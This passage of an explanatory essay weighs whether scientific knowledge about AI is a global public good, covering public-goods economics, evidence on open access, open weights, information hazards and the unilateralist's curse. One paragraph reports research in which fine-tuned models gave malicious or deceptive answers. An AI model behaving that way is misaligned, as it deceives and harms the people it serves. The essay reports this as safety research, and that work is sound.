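# Scientific knowledge about AI as a global public good: open research, shared evaluation and the risks of sharing

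## What makes knowledge a public good, and which knowledge about AI is one

Scientific knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) covers how to build AI systems, what they can do, how they fail and how to test them. Many scientists and governments describe it as a global public good, a resource that every country can use at once and that grows when people share it. They want governments to fund more of it jointly and researchers to publish it. Others answer that some of this knowledge would help people build dangerous systems or weapons, and that nobody can undo a publication. The companies that train the most capable models also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

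Several international statements used the phrase "global public good" for AI in 2024, but their signatories did not all mean the same thing by it. In economics, the term has a narrow definition dating from the 1950s.

### Rival and excludable goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. Rice is rival and a symphony is not, to use examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A good is excludable if its holder can stop other people from using it. Land is excludable because an owner can fence it with the backing of the courts, but street lighting is not, because whoever pays for the lamp cannot keep the neighbours from seeing by it. Paul Samuelson defined non-rival goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good. The international examples in the table come from Blomquist,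 Siegel and colleagues' *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a study by sixteen researchers at institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Club good: a satellite network |
| Non-excludable | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

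Where a good falls in the table depends on technology and law as well as the good itself. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. An AI model can also change places. While a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access, the model is roughly a club good, since millions of people can use it and the company can cut off any of them. If the company lets everyone download the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), it gives up the power to cut people off. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "quasi-public goods", partly because their economic properties change as their abilities grow.

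As Dalrymple noted in *Scientific Knowledge as a Global Public Good* (2003), the term "good" here is neutral about whether the thing benefits society, although people usually presume that it does. In this sense, published instructions for making a nerve agent are as much a public good as a published theorem.

### Why knowledge is only partly public

In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz used a mathematical theorem as an example. A teacher who explains the theorem to a student still knows it afterwards. Thomas Jefferson made the same point in 1813 when he compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first. The theorem is also as true in Russia as in the United States, which makes knowledge of it a global public good. Since one more user costs nothing, Stiglitz concluded that excluding people from knowledge is undesirable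 even when it is possible.

That conclusion assumes that an extra user harms no one else, which Stiglitz had little reason to spell out because he was writing about economic development. Someone who shares a weapon design still loses nothing, but third parties may be killed as a result. The literature on information hazards (risks that arise from the spread of true information) begins from cases like this.

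Knowledge is always non-rival but only partly non-excludable, because secrecy, patents, unwritten skill and the price of equipment keep people from using what others know.

Secrecy can last a long time. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them under surgical drapes for more than three generations (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, 2026). Other doctors adopted forceps only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, published the details in 1723. But most secrets leak something. In Stiglitz's example, a competitor can buy a sample of a new alloy and work out its composition, but may struggle to infer how the firm made it. David's *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003) describes a more general leak. A result that nobody could achieve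 before shows that some method exists, and knowing this helps others find out how to do it.

According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The protection never expires, but it does not stop competitors from reverse-engineering the product. AI companies try to prevent this by contract. ChatGPT's terms of use, for instance, forbid a wide range of reverse-engineering methods, according to a legal analysis quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026).

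A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right for a limited period (typically 17 years when Stiglitz wrote) and requires disclosure of the invention in return. Once rayon had been developed, every other chemist knew that a synthetic fibre was feasible, which was very useful even to those who could not copy rayon. Some firms choose secrecy because a patent discloses so much. A patent holder can also waive royalties, as Volvo did when it let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt, invented in 1959. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States.

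Skill is harder to publish. "You can't make steel by reading a book," Stiglitz said in a talk described in Columbia Business School's *How Learning Creates Growth* (2015). The need for equipment is a similar barrier, and a very high one in AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, found that an open licence does little for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run a system. The university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes in the foreword that no AI system has yet been formally recognised under the UN-backed standard for "digital public goods", while the study's summary says that "very few" meet it.

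Stiglitz would still call knowledge a public good despite these last two barriers. He compares them to the cost of fetching water from a public lake, which does not make the lake any less public. On that definition, a published training recipe is a public good even if only a handful of companies own enough chips to follow it. The definition is sound, but it means that published knowledge can be a public good that most countries are unable to use. Economists often call knowledge an "impure" public good because its holders can capture part of the returns on it.

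### The free-rider problem

Suppose a method for finding a dangerous fault in AI models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five companies, and that everyone can use it once it exists. Together, the companies would gain $20 million, so the method is worth developing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million.

If all five companies split the bill, each pays 2 and gains 4, for a net gain of 2. But a company that drops out still gets the method and keeps the full 4 if the others go ahead. The remaining four then pay 2.5 each, and their net gain falls to 1.5. With three payers it falls to about 0.7, and with two it becomes a loss of 1. Whatever the others do, each company does better by not paying. So no company pays, and all five end up with nothing when each could have gained 2. The total gain of 20 also leaves out the benefit to people outside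 the industry whom the fault might have harmed, so the true loss is larger.

The outcome changes if one participant has much more at stake. If the method is worth 12 to one of the companies, that company will pay the whole cost and the others will benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could be such members for AI safety, supplying some of it for their own reasons whether or not others contribute.

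A developer can also cover its costs by excluding those who don't pay. If it can keep the method secret and license it at 3, it collects 12 from the other four companies. A university laboratory to which the method is worth only 1 then goes without, although serving it would have cost nothing. Stiglitz sees the same trade-off in patents, which reward the inventor by restricting the use of something that is free to share. The alternative is direct public funding. He thinks the case for it is strongest in basic research, where the benefits spread widely and attempts to charge for them slow down later work. In a lecture at Duke University, *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*, Stiglitz (2008) added that patents are only one part of an innovation system, in which trade secrets and being first to market also bring returns.

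Laboratory experiments suggest that people free-ride less than they would if they were purely self-interested. In a typical game, ten students receive €10 each and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all give everything, each leaves with €20. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested students would therefore give nothing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contributions usually reach between 40 and 60 percent of the best possible total. They fall as players repeat the game and rise when players can talk face to face. These results are weak evidence about AI companies, because the students play for small sums and the game has no equivalent of a company's competitors, whom it may want to keep from using its methods.

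### The layers of knowledge about AI

Some knowledge about AI is capability-relevant, meaning it helps someone build a more powerful system. Some is safety-relevant, meaning it helps someone find, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems. The same item can be both. How easily a holder can keep others from using the knowledge also varies a good deal between layers.

| Layer | Can the holder keep others out? | Mainly relevant to |
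|---|---|---|
| Theory and training methods | Yes, until publication or rediscovery | Capability |
| Code | Yes, until release | Capability, apart from testing and monitoring tools |
| Training data | Yes, and sometimes the law demands it | Both |
| Model weights | Yes, until release or theft; not at all afterwards | Capability, with some use for safety research |
| Test methods | Yes, and publication can spoil the test | Safety |
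| Test results | Yes, until publication | Safety, with some hints about capability |
| Incident reports | Yes, unless outsiders notice the incident | Safety |

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, examined most of these layers and why a developer would want to keep each one private. For training methods and model architecture (the internal structure of a model), the reason is commercial. They cite an estimate that improvements in architecture and algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its paper on the model but left such details out of the GPT-4 report, giving competition as a reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such insights increasingly go unpublished. The long-run effect of this secrecy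 is less certain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. It says proprietary methods could slow them considerably, but in the model they still catch up eventually, as long as some progress is shared across the whole field.

Code is easy to copy and easy to hide, and code claimed as a trade secret can contain very little that qualifies as one. In one American dispute over breathalyser software, the supposedly proprietary code turned out to be mostly general algorithms that arguably did not qualify.

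Developers have more varied reasons to keep their data secret. Good datasets are expensive to assemble, especially those built from human feedback. They may contain personal information that privacy law forbids a company to release, or copyrighted work that could expose the company to lawsuits. Yet outside evaluators often need to know what the datasets contain. GPT-4 once drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, which looked impressive to people who did not know that its training data might have included many such drawings.

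Model weights are the layer of AI knowledge that can stop being excludable most abruptly. In early 2025 Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals the weights or downloads them under a licence gets the result in one file. Weights are a working system, so they are mainly relevant to capabilities, but they also help safety researchers, who can run stronger tests when they can inspect a model's internals than when they see only its answers.

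Unlike most knowledge, test questions are partly rival, meaning that one person's use of them can make them less useful to others. If a developer trains a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, the model may score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure, and the questions become much less useful to the next evaluator. Evaluators therefore hold questions back. When OpenAI's o3 model took ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, it was given the "semi-private" questions but not the fully held-out ones. Questions that test for dangerous skills such as cyberattack may also contain harmful information. Neither problem applies to the general procedure for running a test, so evaluators can publish it more safely.

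Evaluation results are easy to share and benefit every user of the model, but they are of little use unless readers know exactly which version the evaluators tested. A company could submit one version for testing and release another. Results can also be capability-relevant news in David's sense, since competitors can learn from a surprising score that some method works.

Incident reports come closest to a textbook public good. The lesson of a failure can protect every other developer and can be copied almost for free, while only the company that discloses the failure is embarrassed by it. Blomquist and colleagues see strong public-good characteristics in the related protocols for responding to incidents. Reports do need care in describing the safeguards that failed, because those details could help other people get around them.

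### Four things that people call a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues compared four documents from 2024 and found that each used the phrase "global public good" for something different. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, applied it to safe and controllable AI systems, which the scientists hoped to secure through safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that September, applies it to scientific understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. A Chinese working report released in Shanghai in July emphasizes governance capacity, meaning workable rules and governments that can learn from one another's rules. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI covered several of these and added development infrastructure, such as training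 and technical resources for countries that lack them. Participants in a workshop that December also proposed human agency, a common stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve the public interest.

These fit the economic definition to different degrees. Safe systems fit best, because nobody can exclude others from the benefit of an avoided catastrophe. Scientific understanding is non-rival but, as the layers show, often excludable. Governance know-how is easy to copy, though the experts who apply it can work in only one place at a time. Development infrastructure fits worst. Blomquist and colleagues list it among the possible public goods but acknowledge that computing power, research money and specialist staff are rival and excludable, which makes them private goods in the economist's sense. Poorer countries may have a strong claim to these resources, but it has to rest on fairness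 or development rather than non-rivalry.

What we treat as the public good affects who has to act. One careless developer can undo everyone's safety, so safe systems call for minimum standards and monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI. A scientific breakthrough needs to happen only once, which favours concentrating money on a few hard problems and then sharing the answers. Common standards depend on many contributors at the same time. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good will dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. They also warn that safety requirements could slow development in countries that had little part in creating the risk, much as poorer countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries.

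How we judge secrecy also depends on whether the public good is safe systems or scientific understanding. Withholding a dangerous method reduces the public good if that good is scientific understanding, but someone who thinks the good is safe systems can favour withholding the method and still claim to be supplying the good. Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether knowledge about AI is a public good in its own right or a means to the good of safety. If it is a means, the case for publishing any particular layer of knowledge depends on how publication affects safety, including through any capability it adds.

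## The case for open research

People who want AI research to stay open rely mainly on an argument about science in general. Scientists work faster when they can build on one another's results. Publishing also lets anyone with the skill check a claim, so outsiders can catch mistakes that insiders miss, and it prevents any single company or government from deciding who gets to understand the technology. Sociologists and economists worked out most of this argument before large AI systems existed, and economists have since measured parts of it.

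### Findings as common property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four rules that scientists expect one another to follow. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the race or nationality of the person making it. Merton was writing while Nazi officials were dividing physics into "Aryan" and "non-Aryan" kinds. Disinterestedness makes scientists answerable to fellow experts, and organized skepticism requires them to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence. Under the fourth rule, scientific findings belong to the whole community. Merton called this rule "communism", in the sense of common ownership, and later writers usually call it communalism.

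Merton's reason was that every discovery depends on other people's earlier work, so the discoverer has little claim to own it and gets recognition instead. Boyle's law carries Robert Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could stop anyone from using it. Scientists win recognition only by publishing, so they also have a selfish reason to obey the rule. Merton's example of someone who broke it was Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Other scientists admired Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton thought the modesty misplaced because it kept the findings from everyone else.

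Merton thought openness also keeps scientists honest. He believed fraud was very rare in science, though he saw no evidence that scientists were better people than anyone else. He thought fraud was rare because other experts can test a published result, and competitors have good reason to do so. However, he gave no figures for fraud, and his argument holds only if somebody does test the results.

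David explained these rules in economic terms. Disclosure lets other researchers confirm or discard a finding quickly and saves them from repeating work. It also brings the finding to people with skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks.

David's account also explains why scientists disclose their findings. A university can check that a researcher turns up at the laboratory, but not how well she thinks, so it has to reward results. A second paper reporting the same finding is worth little, so universities pay a basic salary and add promotions, prizes and prestige for being first. A scientist has to publish to show that she was first. Since other scientists judge the work, she also has a reason to choose problems whose solutions will be useful to them.

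The same rewards discourage checking, because researchers get little credit for repeating an experiment. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies from leading journals. Nearly all the original studies, which had been public for years, had reported statistically significant effects, but only 36 percent of the repeat studies found one. David thought that open science adds to knowledge faster but that companies are better at making money from it, so he did not want open science to replace commercial research. He thought governments must pay for open science because its researchers give their results away.

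### What happened when access changed

Comparing open research with restricted research is misleading if scientists tend to share their best work, since people would use that work more even if it were restricted. Three groups of economists avoided this problem by finding cases where access changed for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the work.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied the sequencing of human genes. From 1996, the publicly funded Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began its own sequencing effort in 1999 and released a draft in 2001. Until the public project had sequenced the same genes, Celera sold its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. These restrictions were fairly mild, because academics could use the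 data free for non-commercial research and everyone knew that the public project would release all the genes by 2003.

Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also looked at whether research on a gene picked up once Celera lost control of it, and whether the genes that Celera held longest did worst. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

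Williams's study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003, a change many observers attribute to the competition. She suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera for releasing its gene sequences might have served society better than the restrictions did.

The second case concerns laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering them. It strictly limited academic use and claimed rights to discoveries that researchers made with the mice. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to sign agreements giving academics a free licence without such claims. Each new kind of mouse is introduced in a scientific paper, so Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, counted later citations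 to 2,171 of these papers, 130 of which described mice covered by the agreements.

Annual citations to the 130 papers rose by 30 percent relative to the other papers, after adjusting for each paper's age. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43 percent later on. Most of the extra citations came from researchers who had not cited the mouse in question before, and they used it to study new topics. The published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the creation of new mice, although losing control over inventions might be expected to discourage inventors. But the agreements covered only academic users, so the study cannot show what would have happened if DuPont had also given up its rights against companies.

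In the third case, a war made access cheaper. From 1942, the United States seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. The price of one handbook of laboratory methods fell from $128 to $84.50. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, followed 334 of these books, whose prices fell by 25 percent on average. They compared citations by authors writing in English, who gained directly from the reprints, with citations by authors writing in other languages. They made the same comparison for Swiss books, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. The programme raised English-language citations to the German books by 67 percent.

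By 1956, both rich and poor American libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Biasi and Moser (2021) attribute the gains to cheaper access, which let scientists at poorer institutions use the books in their own work. The gains were much larger in mathematics than in chemistry. They explain this difference by noting that mathematicians need little more than the book, a pen and some paper, whereas chemists also need a laboratory.

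Some evidence favours openness less clearly. Biasi and Moser cite an experiment by Davis and colleagues, who made randomly chosen articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more within 12 months. Biasi and Moser suspect that a year was too short, and their own data partly support this. American scientists began borrowing the reprinted books only around 1946, four years after the programme started.

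### Open research in AI

The best-known case of cumulative research in AI is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading translation systems of the time mostly processed sentences one word at a time, which made training slow. The transformer relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, so developers can spread training across many chips. It relies on attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had published in 2014.

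The Google team released its code along with the paper. By the end of 2018, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on the design (the T stands for "transformer"), and another group at Google had built BERT, which later helped run the company's search engine. DeepMind afterwards used attention in AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People applied a translation method in fields its inventors had not been working on, much as newcomers did with the mice.

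This is weaker evidence than the three economic studies, because we can't observe what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer secret. The attention mechanism was already public, and someone else might have found a similar design within a year or two. Publication can also hurt the publisher. OpenAI became one of Google's main competitors with products built on Google's idea, and the leading companies now disclose far less about their designs. The transformer also made AI more capable, so someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could cite it as an example of the harm that publication does.

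In more recent cases, outsiders have found errors. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, along with its weights and a description of how it was trained. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the training algorithm, which DeepSeek had published earlier. They found a bias that made answers, especially wrong ones, longer than necessary, and released a corrected version. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit community devoted to running open models, also notes that researchers use such models to reproduce advances in reasoning and coding.

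Open weights have helped with safety research as well. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained language models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect appeared in open models and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. Outsiders could find it in GPT-4o because OpenAI sold a service that let customers train the model further, but they needed a model's weights to study the cause inside it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined an open model from Alibaba and found a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. When they removed the pattern, the behaviour became much rarer, even in versions of the model that they had trained on different data.

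According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), outside researchers can audit an open model for bugs, biases and differences between the developer's claims and the model's behavior. They can also attack it with the tools a real attacker would use, which makes their tests more realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that releasing weights lets more people study a model, look for weaknesses and improve it.

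Checking a claim is harder when the model is closed. A company can update or retire a model that it runs on its own servers, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on the old version. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights avoid many such problems but are sometimes not enough. Researchers may also need the training data, for example to check whether a model saw a test's answers during training. A few families of models, including OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM, come with their data, training code and snapshots saved during training. Even with these models, a badly designed study is unreliable, for instance if its test questions don't measure what the researchers think they measure. Some companies also call a model "open source" while withholding most of this material, which critics call "open-washing".

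The last argument is about power. If only a few companies can examine the strongest systems, everyone else has to rely on what those companies choose to report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists distributing power and reducing single points of failure among the benefits of open weights. It puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so outsiders can study nearly current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions may miss the benefits of AI. Users can also run an open model on their own computers and keep sensitive data to themselves. Releasing a model reduces the developer's power over users, who can then use, inspect and adapt it as they choose. But they rarely have the means to train its successor, and the developer keeps its lead in computing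 power.

### What the Manhattan Declaration commits its signatories to

Many of these themes appear in *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, which Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson sponsored in New York in September 2024. Mila (2024), the Quebec research institute that Bengio directed, dates the signing to 22 September, but GZERO Media's news report, *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*, gives 26 September.

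The declaration does not directly state that scientific understanding of AI is a global public good, though people often cite it as doing so. The phrase "global public good" occurs once, in the heading of the third of ten points, "Fostering AI as a global public good". There, the signatories commit to AI systems that benefit humanity, mentioning health, education, human rights and privacy, but they do not discuss whether AI is rival or excludable. Shared understanding comes up in the title and the introduction, where the signatories describe an urgent need for it but do not call it a public good.

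GZERO Media reported that the signatories wanted to foster AI itself as a public good. In 2025, Blomquist and colleagues instead interpreted the declaration as treating scientific knowledge as the public good, and their comparison of the four statements from 2024 depends on this interpretation. It fits the declaration's title, but the signatories did not put it that way, and an appendix to the same study describes the declaration as promoting AI as a global public good.

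In the fifth point, the signatories commit to "promoting open science and transparent research practices in AI", particularly in work that matters for governance and safety. They do not mention model weights or training methods, or what a scientist should do with a dangerous result. Elsewhere they put safety and beneficial uses ahead of "rapid advancement at any cost". The signatories included a senior vice president of Google, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Both a company with trade secrets and a campaigner worried about catastrophe could accept a commitment worded like this. It shows wide support for open work on safety, but not for publishing everything.

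Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) that transparency lets others verify progress without slowing it. She gives the human genome, climate models and protein structures as examples of what open research has achieved, though the genome is a less clear example than she suggests because Celera, a private company, helped speed up the sequencing. She wrote on the day the UN's new scientific panel on AI published its first assessment, and hoped that the UN talks on AI in Geneva the following week would lead to a commitment to build the infrastructure for open science.

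### What carries over to AI

These studies looked at knowledge that was already public in some form. Anyone could look at Celera's data, scientists had published papers describing the mice, and libraries could buy the German books if they had the money. The studies therefore measured how much partial barriers, such as fees and licences, reduced later research. An AI company that keeps a training method secret creates a higher barrier, because other researchers cannot build on the method until they rediscover it or somebody leaks it. Secrecy may therefore reduce later AI research by more than the 20 to 30 percent that Williams found, but none of these studies measured that.

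The difference between mathematics and chemistry probably applies to AI research as well. Some of it is like mathematics, in that a small university group can do it once it has the paper. This is often true of designing a test or studying the inner workings of a small open model. Training a leading model is more like chemistry, since even a group with the full recipe needs an enormous number of chips. If so, publication helps outside researchers who examine AI systems more than it helps those who hope to build rival ones. It still helps well-funded competitors a good deal, because they already have the chips.

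It is less clear that companies would keep producing the knowledge if they had to share it. The free licences for mice did not reduce the supply of new mice, but academics work partly for recognition, as David explained. An AI company recovers the cost of training by charging for access, which full publication would undercut. This supports Stiglitz's case for public funding, but whether the companies' own methods would be worth publishing is a separate question.

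The greatest difficulty is that the economists counted more research as a gain. That is reasonable for mouse genetics, where an extra paper rarely puts anyone in danger. But if a researcher publishes a technique for removing the safeguards from an AI model, and openness raises the number of people who build on it by 30 percent, the increase could do harm. The same increase would be welcome if the technique found hidden faults in a model. The main benefit of opening access to the mice was that it brought in newcomers with unexpected ideas, but such newcomers could be the main risk of publishing a dangerous technique. The evidence on access therefore supports publishing safety-relevant knowledge much more strongly than publishing capability-relevant knowledge. For open weights, the case for release also depends on how much they add to what people with harmful aims could already do.

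Some benefits of openness do not require full publication. A few competent outsiders with enough access may be enough to find an error in a developer's safety claim, provided that they are free to report what they find. Merton's argument about honesty requires only experts who can check a result and have a reason to try. The gains from new entrants are harder to get through limited access. Most of the additional work on the mice came from researchers who had not cited those mice before, and a list of approved users drawn up in advance might well have left many of them out.

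## The case for withholding dangerous knowledge

The case for withholding some knowledge about AI rests on two facts. Knowledge is worth sharing because many people can use it at once, but those people can include criminals. A method for finding faults in software works as well for a thief as for the company that wrote the software. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a laboratory that withholds a result can still release it later. Many people who make this case agree that most research should be open.

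DeepNude, a program released in 2019, turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Hagendorff (2019) recounts in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that its developers stopped selling it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through various online platforms. He calls knowledge "forbidden" when people consider it too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, and he covers only cases where the danger comes from making it public. In his view, whether a finding counts as forbidden also depends on the society. In 2018, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study in which neural networks detected people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Such a tool is far more dangerous in a country that persecutes gay people. Kosinski and Wang defended publishing the study by arguing that people cannot protect themselves, and lawmakers cannot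 act, unless they know about the threat.

### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued information hazards, the risks that arise when harmful truths spread or could spread. He sorted them partly by the form in which the information spreads. The forms that matter most for AI research are easiest to see in a harmless setting, such as a school where some pupils want to cheat in an exam.

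The answer key is a data hazard because the harm comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. With an idea hazard, the general idea can cause harm without the details. If pupils learn that the teacher reuses questions from old papers, they can find the papers themselves. Similarly, a well-prepared team may need only the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission. A successful demonstration helps such a team further, as David noted of scientific results in general.

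An attention hazard arises when somebody points to information that is already public. A teacher who warns the class not to look at a certain page of the school website prompts them to look at it. Bostrom thought defenders run this risk when they discuss their worst weaknesses in public, since an attacker would otherwise have to search through many possible methods. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

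People who discuss dangerous research often call step-by-step instructions "recipes". A school example would be a guide to scoring marks on questions one does not understand. Bostrom has no separate category for recipes, but he counts a blueprint as data, and a recipe belongs there too. His "template hazard" is instead an example that others imitate, sometimes without noticing. Younger pupils may copy a popular older pupil who never revises, even without instructions.

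These distinctions help an author see what a partial disclosure would achieve. Hagendorff ranks the ways of sharing an AI result, from least to most: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer cannot run), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a finished product. Each step up lowers the skill an attacker needs. In 2019 the creators of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, released only the pseudocode, to avoid harming poker players and online poker companies. This withheld the details, but would-be cheats could still learn from the announcement that such a program was possible.

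Secret research can still do damage because secrets leak. Bostrom considered a country that has a large lead in military technology but can hide only about one generation of weapons from its enemy. If the country speeds up its research, the enemy also advances faster, so both sides end up with deadlier weapons and the lead stays the same. Such a country might be safer if it did less research.

### The unilateralist's curse

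Anyone who has a risky finding must judge whether publishing it would do more good than harm, and careful, well-meaning people sometimes judge wrongly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyzed what happens when several people have the same finding and each can publish it alone.

Suppose that publishing a finding would be harmful, and that each group able to publish it has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If *n* groups judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the finding gets out with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten groups and a 5 percent chance of error each, that probability is about 40 percent.

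| Groups holding the finding | Each errs 1% of the time | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | nearly 100% |

To bring the risk for ten groups back down to 5 percent, each group would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5 percent. This holds even if no group is selfish or reckless. The average judgement of the ten groups may be right, but the most optimistic group decides. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins and so often pays too much. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

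The 40 percent figure depends on the groups judging independently. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so their mistakes probably overlap, and if they all made the same mistakes the risk would stay at 5 percent. But laboratories also differ in how much they worry about AI. If one of the ten has a 50 percent chance of approving the finding for publication, the risk is at least 50 percent however careful the other nine are.

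Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. Groups could pool their evidence and reasoning, but this fails when the evidence is itself dangerous. A group that cannot talk to the others can still suppose that they have all decided against publishing, and adjust its own estimate accordingly. In one version of the model, where the typical error is 1, someone judging alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two judges, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, about 1.

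The groups could also leave the decision to somebody else. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or publish only if they expect a majority would agree. Dissenters can keep their opinion as long as they act on the decision, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Bostrom and colleagues discuss the main drawback of deference, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession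 against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that scholars of past ages may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of boldness. Science now rewards originality with prizes, so that old restraint has weakened. This is plausible, but they offer no count of good and bad unilateral acts.

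A vote also requires a decision about who can take part. If only the groups able to publish vote, those who thought the research too dangerous to begin have no say, which biases the result towards publication. Requiring unanimity to publish would be worse in another way, because it gives every group a veto. If each of ten groups has a 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking a useful finding, the same formula gives a 40 percent chance that at least one does. The groups can still publish the finding later, but people who needed it in the meantime will have gone without it.

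### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined whether AI developers should publish their methods and code at all. He thought nearly any increase in openness would do good in the near future, mainly by spreading useful technology. But he worried about the last stages before somebody builds a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds human abilities.

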